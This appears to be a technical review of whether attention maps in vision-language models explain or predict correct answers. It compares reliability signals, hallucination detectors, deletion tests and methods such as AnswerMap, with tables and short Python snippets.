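Sinks may also explain a pattern that Mann and colleagues call early locking. LLaVA's attention to the image sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then changes little for about 28 layers. They suggest that the model selects its visual features early and that later maps are an outdated record of this selection. But the extreme hidden-state values that mark sinks also first appear at layer 2 in this model, so the sharpening could instead be the sinks forming.

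The papers' main example has the same problem. PaliGemma was given an image of a dog wearing a red collar on a surfboard, and it answered "No" when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The attention map had a single focus and an entropy of 0.321, equivalent to an even spread over about 1.4 patches. That is too narrow to cover a dog, and the focus could be a sink that happened to lie on the animal. The model gave "No" a probability of only 54.6 per cent, so the uncertainty was already visible in its output.

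The study is therefore good evidence against trusting a map just because it is sharp. It is weaker evidence about maps that are bright over the correct object, since it didn't measure this across the 3,090 samples.

### Better predictors of correctness

A learned classifier might find a pattern that the two simple measures miss. Mann and colleagues trained one on 11 features of the attention maps, and it predicted whether answers were correct with an accuracy of 52 to 55 per cent, close to chance. A separate neural network did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE when given LLaVA's complete average map from each of the 32 layers, 18,432 numbers in all. The attention weights therefore contain some information about correctness, but a viewer couldn't read it from a heat map.

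Two other signals predicted correctness better. For self-consistency, the researchers sampled ten answers to the same question and counted how many matched the most common one. For the hidden-state probe, they trained a small classifier to predict correctness from the vector output by one of the model's layers. The table compares the signals on POPE by AUROC.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
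|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Network trained on all attention maps | 0.725 | – | – |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Self-consistency had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness, and when all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time. On the common AUROC scale, it is only about 0.06 ahead of LLaVA's trained attention network, which needs one answer instead of ten, though the correlation makes its lead over the attention measures look very large.

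In one counting question, the image contained three baseball players and LLaVA's attention formed three separate clusters, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92 per cent. Mann and colleagues report that sampled answers to such questions often switch between "Four" and "Three", which lowers the self-consistency score and reveals the model's uncertainty.

Masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape doesn't predict correctness. But they give no figure for masking random patches, so the losses show that the models use the image but not that these patches matter more than others.

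### How far to trust these figures

The three models have 3 to 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The results may not carry over to newer or larger LVLMs, as Mann and colleagues acknowledge.

The reporting also has errors or gaps. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports the same AUROC for the hidden-state probe on POPE and LLaVA-Bench for each of the three models. Identical results to three decimal places are very unlikely on such different benchmarks, and the other paper gives PaliGemma 0.834 on LLaVA-Bench instead of 0.738. Even correct LLaVA-Bench values would be imprecise, because holding out a fifth of 90 questions leaves 18 for testing.

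One table lists Qwen2-VL's accuracy as 28.8 per cent, compared with 67.6 for LLaVA and 78.6 for PaliGemma. According to a footnote in *Where Reliability Lives*, the Qwen2-VL figure covers only counting questions, and the model scored 87.4 per cent on POPE. The sample size is also unclear, because three models answering 3,090 questions each would produce 9,270 answers, but the published intervals are as wide as expected for 3,090. A conference abstract for *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports the same near-zero correlation for more than 50,000 samples.

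The claim that hidden-state probes exceed 0.95 holds for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL on POPE, but the probe on PaliGemma reached 0.738, below self-consistency. Results also depend heavily on the layer and type of probe. A linear probe on LLaVA's final layer reached only 0.620.

### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing But Not Believing*, tested whether attention falls on the part of the image that contains the answer. They used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. The four sets of questions they chose are mostly about reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. They counted an image patch as evidence if it overlapped a box, then compared the average attention on evidence patches with the average on other patches in each layer.

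The deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence whether the model answered correctly or wrongly. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but not believing". The wrong answers included refusals, partial answers and made-up answers. In one case the model connected the brand name "Logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

This result is reported as an average for each layer, so it doesn't give the share of wrong answers where attention was on the evidence. A few strongly focused maps could raise the average. Even so, the result helps explain why a map focused on the evidence is a weak reason to trust an answer. The table uses invented numbers for 100 answers, in which attention falls on the evidence for 90 per cent of correct answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones.

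| | Attention on the evidence | Attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong answers | 17 | 3 |
| Share correct | 81% | 73% |

Before looking at the attention map, a user would expect 80 per cent of the answers to be correct. Seeing attention on the evidence raises the chance that an answer is correct to only 81 per cent. If attention fell on the evidence for only 20 per cent of the wrong answers, the same map would raise that chance from 80 to 95 per cent. The map's usefulness therefore depends on how much attention differs between correct and wrong answers, and a model that locates the evidence well can have similar maps for both.

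The best layers locate the evidence well. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 had an average AUROC of 0.92 for telling evidence patches from other patches. Layer 14 also contains the model's two top-ranked localisation heads. This AUROC measures where the attention falls, while the earlier ones measure how well a signal predicts correct answers.

### What highlighting the evidence achieved

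If a model finds the evidence but doesn't use it, making the evidence more prominent might help. Liu and colleagues tested this with Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA):

1. Use 100 questions with marked evidence to choose the tenth of the layers whose attention best matches it.
2. For a new question, run the model as far as the first answer token and average the attention of the chosen layers.
3. Replace any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with their average, which removes many isolated bright spots.
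4. Smooth the map and use it to darken the rest of the image, by up to half.
5. Ask the question again with the darkened image.

Across eight models, this raised the exact-match score by an average of 5.67 percentage points, with gains from 3.6 to 11.1 points. A second score, which gives credit for partly matching words, rose by 6.83 points. Asking the model to concentrate on the visual evidence, without changing the image, had almost no effect on exact match.

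Four of the eight models used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead of their own, because LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran out of memory when the researchers tried to extract their attention weights. LLaVA-NeXT-7B had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but it was guided by another model's attention, so the gain doesn't show whether it had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average, so the benefit doesn't depend on using another model's maps.

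The prompt's wording is a more serious problem. With the darkened image, the model received an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially the highlighted region. This instruction alone could raise the score in tests where the correct answer is usually text in the image. The simpler instruction that Liu and colleagues tested lacked this restriction.

The scores also conflict with their published definitions. Several models have a lower average for partial matches than for exact matches, which should be impossible because an answer that matches exactly should receive full marks on both measures. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the original scores are 38.5 for exact matches and 33.3 for partial ones. The exact-match scoring was probably more lenient than described, for example by accepting longer answers that contain the right words. If so, some of the gain in the partial-match score could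 come from shorter answers.

Highlighting probably helps, since other methods that alter the image using the model's attention or gradients also raised the scores. But it may help by removing distracting text, which would make the evidence easier to read, rather than by making the model use evidence it had already read correctly.

### Detecting invented objects from shifts in attention

The strongest case for treating attention as a warning sign comes from CADMP, a detector that Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*. It is designed to find object hallucinations, which are objects that a model mentions although they aren't in the image.

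CADMP looks at how the map for an object's name changes from one layer to the next. It averages the heads in each layer, rescales the image attention to sum to 1, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between neighbouring layers:

Kᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / pᵢ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is a patch's share of the attention in layer i, and the sum runs over all patches. If two patches have equal shares in one layer and 0.6 and 0.4 in the next, K is 0.02. If they have 0.9 and 0.1 in the next layer instead, K is 0.37. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so each object name has 31 values of K. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the shifts in the middle layers were larger on average for invented objects than for real ones.

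The detector then finds the largest shift and takes the attention map from the layer just before it. It masks the 30 per cent of the image where the map is brightest with grey, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the object's name falls. A small neural network, trained on examples labelled as real or invented, combines the shifts with the probabilities before and after masking.

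The table gives the detector's accuracy and AUROC. The next column shows the AUROC of output entropy, a simple measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens. The last column shows how the detector performed after training on the other yes/no dataset. Pascal VOC tests the same thing as POPE. The captions are free-form descriptions of photographs.

| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | Output entropy, AUROC | Detector trained on the other dataset, AUROC |
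|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 82.0% | 0.874 | 0.726 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions | 87.6% | 0.826 | 0.654 | – |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, captions | 89.0% | 0.871 | 0.624 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | 84.9% | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | 85.8% | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.744 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, POPE | 88.2% | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.755 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Pascal VOC | 94.5% | 0.949 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
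| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pascal VOC | 96.5% | 0.921 | 0.909 | 0.876 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B, Pascal VOC | 97.5% | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.826 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector works on the captions. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six other detectors all had an accuracy of about 87 per cent, even though some had an AUROC below 0.7. This suggests that about 87 per cent of the objects in its captions were real, so a detector could reach that accuracy by treating every object as real.

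By AUROC, CADMP is far better than output entropy on captions but only about as good on POPE. When the researchers trained CADMP on one yes/no dataset and tested it on the other, output entropy did better in five of the six comparisons. The detector therefore seems to learn patterns that are partly specific to the dataset. Anyone using it on a new kind of image should first test it on labelled examples of that kind.

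### How much comes from attention

Wen and colleagues also tested the two parts of the detector separately on the captions:

| Information used | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifts only | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
| Probabilities before and after masking | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| Both | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |

Nearly all the performance comes from attention. Adding the probabilities raises the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.023 but requires running the model again on the masked image. The probabilities alone do about as well as output entropy in two models and worse in the third, so masking seems to add little.

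This result does not necessarily contradict the near-zero correlations in the VLM Reliability Probe, because the two studies used attention differently. Mann and colleagues reduced each map to a measure of its sharpness, while CADMP uses the sequence of changes across all layers. In a separate test on LLaVA's captions, the full sequence reached an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.782 for its average and 0.727 for its largest value, so reducing the sequence to a single number loses useful information. The network that Mann and colleagues trained on all of LLaVA's attention maps also beat chance, so both studies suggest that the information is spread across layers.

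The attention shifts could also reflect an object's position in the caption rather than poor use of the image. Objects mentioned late may be invented more often, and the model's attention when it names them may differ because more text precedes them. A detector could then partly learn position instead of whether the object is real. Comparing real and invented objects at similar positions would test this.

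The studies disagree more directly about the model's own uncertainty. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, Wen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.811 for output entropy, while Mann and colleagues report 0.502. Mann and colleagues used only the adversarial part of POPE, but harder questions seem unlikely to reduce the AUROC to chance. Their low figures for the model's confidence are therefore doubtful, and may have made the hidden-state probe look better by comparison.

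### Choosing a sign of reliability

For yes/no and other short-answer questions, the probability of the answer is the easiest signal to compute and a reasonable first choice. Mann and colleagues' results on VQA v2 and TextVQA, two sets of questions about photographs, support this more than their POPE results do. On VQA v2 and TextVQA, the model's confidence beat the hidden-state probe in three of six comparisons, with an AUROC as high as 0.892.

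A hidden-state probe or an attention detector can do better, but both need access to the model's internals and labelled answers for training. Mann and colleagues recommend the probe only if it reaches an AUROC of at least 0.90 on separate test data, and self-consistency otherwise. Self-consistency needs only the model's answers, so it also works with closed models, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

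An attention map is more useful for investigating an answer that another signal has already marked as doubtful. If the model names the wrong shirt colour and the map is bright over another man's shirt, the model may have confused the two people. If the map is bright over the right shirt, the mistake may have arisen later. A deletion test can then check whether the answer depended on that region.

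## Does removing the highlighted region change the answer?

The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied classifiers in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the model classifies the text from the average. If the weights explained the decision, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different decision.

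Attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word, where 1 means full agreement. Jain and Wallace then froze the trained model and searched for weights that were as different as possible from its own but gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" in "what a waste of time" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Moving the attention to other words, including "was", left the score at 0.01.

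A likely reason is that the recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer is applied. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both encode the reviewer's verdict, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. LVLMs also mix information, both in the vision encoder and in every layer of the language model.

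In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that this search detached the weights from the model that computes them. A trained model computes its weights for every review with the same parameters, while the search could pick new weights for each review. The search therefore showed that different weights can fit the same prediction, but not that the model could have produced them. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such adversarial weights performed less reliably than learned ones. So the learned weights contain useful information, although this doesn't make any particular map a correct explanation.

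In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a method similar to attention knockout. They set a text's highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, but in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. This surprised them because the layer they tested typically assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences.

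Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the classification changed. Removing the items with the highest attention weights first often took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering them by gradients took fewer still. In ten of 16 models that mixed information between words before applying attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

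The 2019 test removes a vector after the network has mixed the words, so it measures the importance of that vector, not of the original word or sentence. The models were also much simpler than LVLMs. Nearly everything the classifier learned about the text passed through one final attention layer, while an LVLM has hundreds of heads and information can bypass any one of them in many ways. The 2019 results are a good reason to test attention maps in LVLMs, but they can't replace those tests.

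### Two tests for any map

*AnswerMap* describes a new kind of map and two tests that compare it with older maps. Neither test requires a person to mark the correct region.

In the pointing test, the model receives a phrase such as "the man in the yellow shirt" and writes the coordinates of the object. The researchers then check whether the map is bright at that point. They report an AUC, which is the probability that the map gives the cell containing the point a higher value than a random cell, with 0.5 being chance. The test compares the map with the model's answer, so it still works when the model points at the wrong man.

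The deletion test uses questions that the model answers correctly with the full image. The researchers divide the image into an 8×8 grid, paint the map's eight brightest cells grey and ask the question again. These cells cover 12.5 per cent of the image. As a control, they do the same with eight random cells.

### Building a map from rows and columns

The new map doesn't use attention weights. The program cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time, and asks whether the thing in the query is present. From the model's scores for "yes" and "no", it calculates the probability

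p = e^(score of "yes") / (e^(score of "yes") + e^(score of "no"))

Each cell's value is the probability for its row multiplied by the probability for its column (an outer product). Suppose K is 2 and the man stands at the bottom right. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for the top row, 0.9 for the bottom row, 0.2 for the left column and 0.8 for the right column.

| | Left column, 0.2 | Right column, 0.8 |
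|---|---|---|
| Top row, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Bottom row, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

With two rows and two columns, this takes four questions for four cells, so it saves nothing. With eight of each, 16 questions give values for 64 cells. However, the answers only show which rows and columns contain a match, not which cells do. If the two-by-two grid had a matching man at the top left and another at the bottom right, all four bands might have a probability of 0.9. Every cell would then have a value of 0.81, including the two empty ones.

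Occlusion, the older method closest to AnswerMap, covers one cell of the full image at a time and records how much the answer's probability falls. It needs 65 runs for the same grid. Occlusion tests whether the answer needs a cell when everything else is visible, while AnswerMap tests whether the model can recognise the object in a band shown on its own. On Qwen3-VL-4B, an AnswerMap took 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.80 for occlusion and 0.07 for an attention map. AnswerMap also ran on a closed model, GPT-6-sol, because it uses only token probabilities.

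### How often the answer changed

The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers that changed in the deletion test. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and the relationships between them. The relevancy maps use Chefer and colleagues' method.

| Region deleted | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
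| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| Relevancy map | 36.8 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| Token activation map | 33.2 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Attention, selected layer | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Random cells outside every method's region | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

On TextVQA, deleting the attended cells changed answers more than twice as often as deleting random ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with 400 questions. Attention was clearly a worse guide than the other methods there, but it contained some information about what the answer depended on. *AnswerMap*'s conclusion that attention fails the test is therefore too strong for this dataset.

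On GQA, attention in the selected layer did no better than random cells. It did 1.5 percentage points worse, but that is at most 12 answers out of 800 and could easily be chance. Relevancy maps, which also use attention weights, did find regions that mattered on these questions, so multiplying the weights by gradients evidently made a large difference.

In the pointing test on the same model, AnswerMap had an AUC of 0.824, relevancy maps had 0.656 and occlusion had 0.649. Attention had 0.380, well below chance, but on Qwen3-VL-8B it reached 0.634 and was the best of the older methods. The published deletion results for attention cover only the 4B model, so it is unclear whether attention would also do better on that test in the 8B model.

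AnswerMap's developers attribute the low AUC to attention sinks. Sinks can ruin a map's appearance, but a few of them hardly affect the AUC, because it depends on the order of the cells. Ten sinks among 200 cells would lower it from 0.50 to about 0.48. A bias towards the edges of the image, which *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports in the visual attention of LVLMs, could lower it much more. The objects in the pointing test tend to be near the middle of the image. The centre lay inside the described object 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 24.8 per cent for a random point. A map that favours the edges would therefore rank the objects' cells low.

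### Was the comparison fair to attention?

The attention maps in this comparison were answer-free, meaning the program computed them without using the model's answer. AnswerMap doesn't state which token's weights it used or whether it averaged them over the heads. It most likely averaged the last prompt token's weights over the heads, which is the simplest choice.

Using the last prompt row and averaging over heads could each put attention at a disadvantage. The last prompt row produces a one-token answer, but a TextVQA answer may take several tokens, each with its own row. Kadir and Sonntag's experiments also suggest that a model may attend to the important part of the image in the question's rows. Averaging over heads hides the few that attend to the named object.

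The choice of layer is also odd. The researchers compared all 36 layers on 200 examples and selected layer 15 as the best, but the last layer had a higher AUC in the pointing test (0.464 compared with 0.380). They may have selected layer 15 because its map's centre of mass correlated better with the model's point (0.224, compared with −0.036 for the last layer). A layer selected this way may not be the best one for the deletion test, especially for questions about writing.

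They tried a version of Kang and colleagues' localisation heads, and deleting the highlighted cells changed no more answers than deleting random ones. But they selected the heads separately for each image and did not test choosing them in advance, which Kang and colleagues had found much more accurate.

These differences may explain why Hutchinson and her co-authors reached a favourable conclusion about attention maps of charts. They used the rows that produced each answer token and summed all the layers, rather than relying on a single row or layer. Charts also resemble TextVQA, because the evidence for a number is often a single bar or label that a small deletion can hide. A map can also pass a deletion test without being the best map available. Attention would pass on TextVQA too if it only had to beat random regions.

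### When the answer is in two places

A deletion test can reject a correct map if the image contains the same information twice. Suppose a football player has the number 7 on both his shirt and his shorts, and the question asks for his number. The model gives "7" a probability of 0.99 with the full image, 0.97 with either number covered and 0.10 with both covered. If the model read the number from the shirt, a map that highlights only the shirt is faithful, but covering the shirt doesn't change the answer because the model can then read the shorts.

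Occlusion has the same problem and would give each copy of the number a score of only 0.02. AnswerMap would highlight both copies, because either one is enough for the model to recognise the number. This makes AnswerMap better at finding all the evidence, but it can't show which copy the model used.

Serrano and Smith suggested a similar explanation for the many texts whose classification didn't change. A text about sport may mention it in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify the text. The problem also seems common in LVLMs. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 paper by Xurui Song and colleagues, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, for the finding that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input. In one frequent pattern, no attended region is necessary by itself.

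Researchers can reduce this problem by also removing several regions together, or by showing the model only the highlighted region. If the shirt alone is enough for the model to answer "7", the map has highlighted sufficient evidence, even though removing the shirt doesn't change the answer.

### Pixels are not tokens

Attention weights apply to tokens, but a deletion test usually changes pixels. The vision encoder can carry information about the shirt into a token at the wall's position. If the language model gets it from that token, an attention map that is bright over the wall is correct. Painting the wall grey won't remove the information, because it comes from the shirt's pixels, so the map would fail the test despite being correct.

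In *Where To Look?*, Naren Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, which involves corrupting an input and then restoring parts of the model's internal state to see which ones bring back the original output. The image tokens with the strongest effects often lay outside the region the question was about, and larger LVLMs showed a similar pattern.

Covering the pixels tests whether the answer depended on the visible shirt. Replacing or blocking a token, as Neo and colleagues did, tests whether the language model needed the information stored in that token, so an attention map can pass one test and fail the other.

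### Images with holes in them

Grey squares make a photograph unlike most images in an LVLM's training data, and this alone may change the answer. The type of covering made little difference in the AnswerMap experiments. Blurring the highlighted cells changed 54.0 per cent of the TextVQA answers, and covering them with grey changed 53.4 per cent.

A changed answer doesn't always mean that the original answer depended on the deleted region. The researchers also deleted the whole image to find the questions that Qwen3-VL-4B could answer correctly without it. Deleting only the AnswerMap region still changed 22.0 per cent of its answers to these questions. With part of the image missing, the model may have read other writing that was still visible and answered with that. In the three other models, deleting the region changed 20.6 to 31.1 per cent of such answers.

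A changed answer doesn't show that the original was well founded. On POPE, deleting the highlighted region changed 41.0 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct "yes" answers and 69.5 per cent of its "yes" answers about objects that weren't in the image. Deleting random cells changed 1.4 per cent of the correct answers and 11.2 per cent of the wrong ones. The wrong answers were easier to change in both tests, so they would look especially faithful to a user who tested only the highlighted region.

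A mask of the same shape, moved to other parts of the image, is a better control than randomly chosen cells. If the bright cells form a block, masking them can hide a whole sign, while masking the same number of scattered cells may leave it readable. The code below uses the 24×24 `grid` from the heat map to make a mask of the brightest 12.5 per cent of tokens and 15 shifted copies.

```python
mask = torch.zeros(576)
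mask[grid.flatten().topk(72).indices] = 1
mask = mask.reshape(24, 24)

steps = (0, 6, 12, 18)
controls = [mask.roll((dy, dx), (0, 1))
            for dy in steps for dx in steps if dy or dx]
```

The user can enlarge each mask to the size of the image, blur the marked pixels, and record the log-probability of the original answer. A shifted mask that crosses the edge of the image continues on the opposite side, which can split a block in two. If blurring the highlighted region lowers the log-probability more than blurring any of the 15 shifted copies does, the p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so a single image gives only moderate evidence. Mann and colleagues reported no random control for their masking test.

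### Searching for the map that passes

A program can also search directly for the region whose removal has the most effect. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, extended such a method, iGOS++, to LVLMs that write free text. They begin by finding the words that depend on the image. For each answer token, they compare its probability with the original image and with a completely blurred one:

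LLR = ln P(token | image) − ln P(token | blurred image)

If "yellow" has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.02 without it, its LLR is 3.4. If "is" has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, its LLR is 0.05. Only tokens above a threshold count towards the score, so words that follow from grammar don't affect the map.

The program then uses gradients to adjust a mask in small steps, so that the answer's score falls when the highlighted region is blurred and rises when only that region is visible. Penalties keep the region small and smooth. The table shows results on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that are hard to answer without the image. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Grad-CAM is an older method that uses gradients.

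| Map | LLaVA-1.5-7B, deletion | LLaVA-1.5-7B, insertion | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.689 | 0.372 | 0.406 | 0.550 |
| Relevancy map | 0.869 | 0.283 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Optimised map | 0.292 | 0.953 | 0.317 | 0.870 |

The optimised map should score best in this comparison, because its search optimises nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. Its scores are most useful for showing how much better the other maps could be. Relevancy maps had the worst deletion scores here but did well in the AnswerMap experiments, which used newer models and different questions. Shen found that the scores of relevancy maps also depend heavily on which layers the program includes.

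An optimised map shows which pixels the answer depends on, but not how the model used them. It is a good reference for checking an attention map, though optimising it takes many runs of the model and requires the model's gradients.

Xing and colleagues also measured how many answers depended on the image at all. For 25.3 per cent of the MMVP questions they tested, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 per cent. When blurring the whole image has little effect on the answer, a deletion test can't show that any one region matters. It is therefore sensible to blur the whole image first, which takes only one extra run.

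### Training models to depend on what they attend to

Most LVLMs are trained to produce correct text, and that training doesn't require their attention maps to be good explanations. Two projects from 2026 include attention in the training.

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a small attention module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model breaks a question into smaller ones that it can check against the image. For each one, the module uses 32 learned queries to collect information from the image and passes the resulting vectors to the language model. The last stage of training gave the model a reward for a correct answer and a further reward if the module's attention also resembled a map from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

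| Image regions masked | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| Random regions | 77.7% |
| Regions the module attended to most | 36.5% |

Masking the attended regions lowered accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1. Guessing on V\* gives about 36 per cent, so masking the attended regions left the model with almost no useful information. This indicates that the maps had highlighted the evidence the model needed to answer.

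The maps come from the added module, not from the language model's attention. The language model also receives the image in the usual way, and masking the pixels removes the region from both inputs, so the test doesn't show that the answer depended on the module. The questions in V\* also suit a map that can find a named object. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the test on a version without the attention reward, so it is unclear how much the reward improved the maps.

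An, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *NAS-PO*, trained the attention of the language model itself. They took the row that produces each answer token, averaged the heads of the last layer, and split the result into two parts:

attention on a patch = m × ρ

Here m is the image's total share of the attention and ρ is the patch's share of that total. This separates how much of a word's attention goes to the image from how that attention is distributed across patches.

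NAS-PO builds on GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. NAS-PO gives answers with more attention on the image a larger effect on training, whether they are right or wrong. It also adds a penalty that keeps the model's attention close to the patterns that accompanied successful answers. Wrong answers don't count as examples of bad attention, because the mistake may have come from later reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy rose from 63.5 per cent with GRPO to 68.0 per cent with both changes.

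To test the maps, An and colleagues ranked the patches by ρ and removed either the top or the bottom 15 per cent. The share of answers that changed was 0.31 higher when they removed the top patches than when they removed the bottom ones for NAS-PO, compared with 0.13 higher for GRPO alone. After NAS-PO training, even an average over all the heads of the last layer, usually a poor choice for a map, separated important patches from unimportant ones fairly well.

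The bottom 15 per cent of patches are an easy comparison, because they may be blank margins that are irrelevant to the answer. Random patches would be a harder comparison. An and colleagues don't claim that the maps give a complete causal account of the model's reasoning.

The larger difference may not mean that the maps improved. If training made the model rely more on the image and less on guesses from the text, removing important patches would change more answers even if the ranking of the patches stayed the same. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could remove the patches that the GRPO model ranks highest and then ask the NAS-PO model the question. If this changed as many answers as removing the patches that the NAS-PO model itself ranks highest, the improvement would be in how the model uses the image rather than in its attention map.

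## Attention during step-by-step reasoning

Many LVLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token they write has its own attention rows. vStream can display the resulting maps while the model is still writing. From the sequence of maps, a user can see at which word the model attended to a particular part of the image. But the written reasoning makes the last map harder to interpret. If the model writes "the man is wearing a yellow shirt" early in its reasoning and "Answer: yellow" 200 tokens later, it can copy the colour from its own text. The map for the final word may then show little attention to the image, even though the answer came from the photograph.

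### Following attention through a response

In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) measured how attention moves between the parts of the context as a model generates text. They tested LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B and 7B) and Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B). Their main task, Fruit-Math, combines a photograph of a fruit with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using a fixed sentence for each. Because neither part helps with the other, attention to the image during the first sentence should concern the fruit.

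For each generated token, the researchers took the attention row that produced it, averaged it over all heads and layers, and separately added up the weights on the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the earlier output. They then subtracted each part's average over all tokens and examples from its total. This removes constant attention, such as the roughly 30 per cent that LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave to the first token of the prompt in one example. The code below makes a similar calculation for a single LLaVA-1.5 answer, with the puzzle and instruction combined into one text total.

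```python
n = inputs["input_ids"].shape[1]
shares = []
for step in out.attentions:
    row = torch.stack([a[0, :, -1].float().mean(0) for a in step]).mean(0)
    image = row[image_columns].sum()
    shares.append(torch.stack(
        [image, row[:n].sum() - image, row[n:].sum()]))
shares = torch.stack(shares)
change = shares - shares.mean(0)
```

Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it wrote the number. When the instruction reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks reversed too. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again when the model moved from the fruit to the puzzle. When the model answered two questions about one chart, attention to the image peaked once for each answer, so it does not simply decline from the first word to the last. Attention to the earlier output grew throughout, which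 is partly expected because there was more of it.

Attention to the image was high both in the row that produced "strawberry" and in the next row, where "strawberry" was the query token. A user who pairs words with the wrong rows may therefore still see a bright map for "strawberry" and miss the mistake.

### Blocking the image at one word

Gupta and colleagues tested whether these peaks matter by blocking attention to the image at chosen points. The table shows how often the models named the fruit correctly, as a percentage.

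| Attention to the image blocked | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit's name, for the current token only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, for all text after the image | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| During "The fruit in the image is", for all text after the image | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

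In both 7B models, cutting off the other text as well lowered accuracy by a further 18 percentage points, so some of the information about the fruit had reached the name through other tokens. The 0.5B model did worse with the narrower block because it more often generated text denying that there was a fruit or used a word from the puzzle, such as "money".

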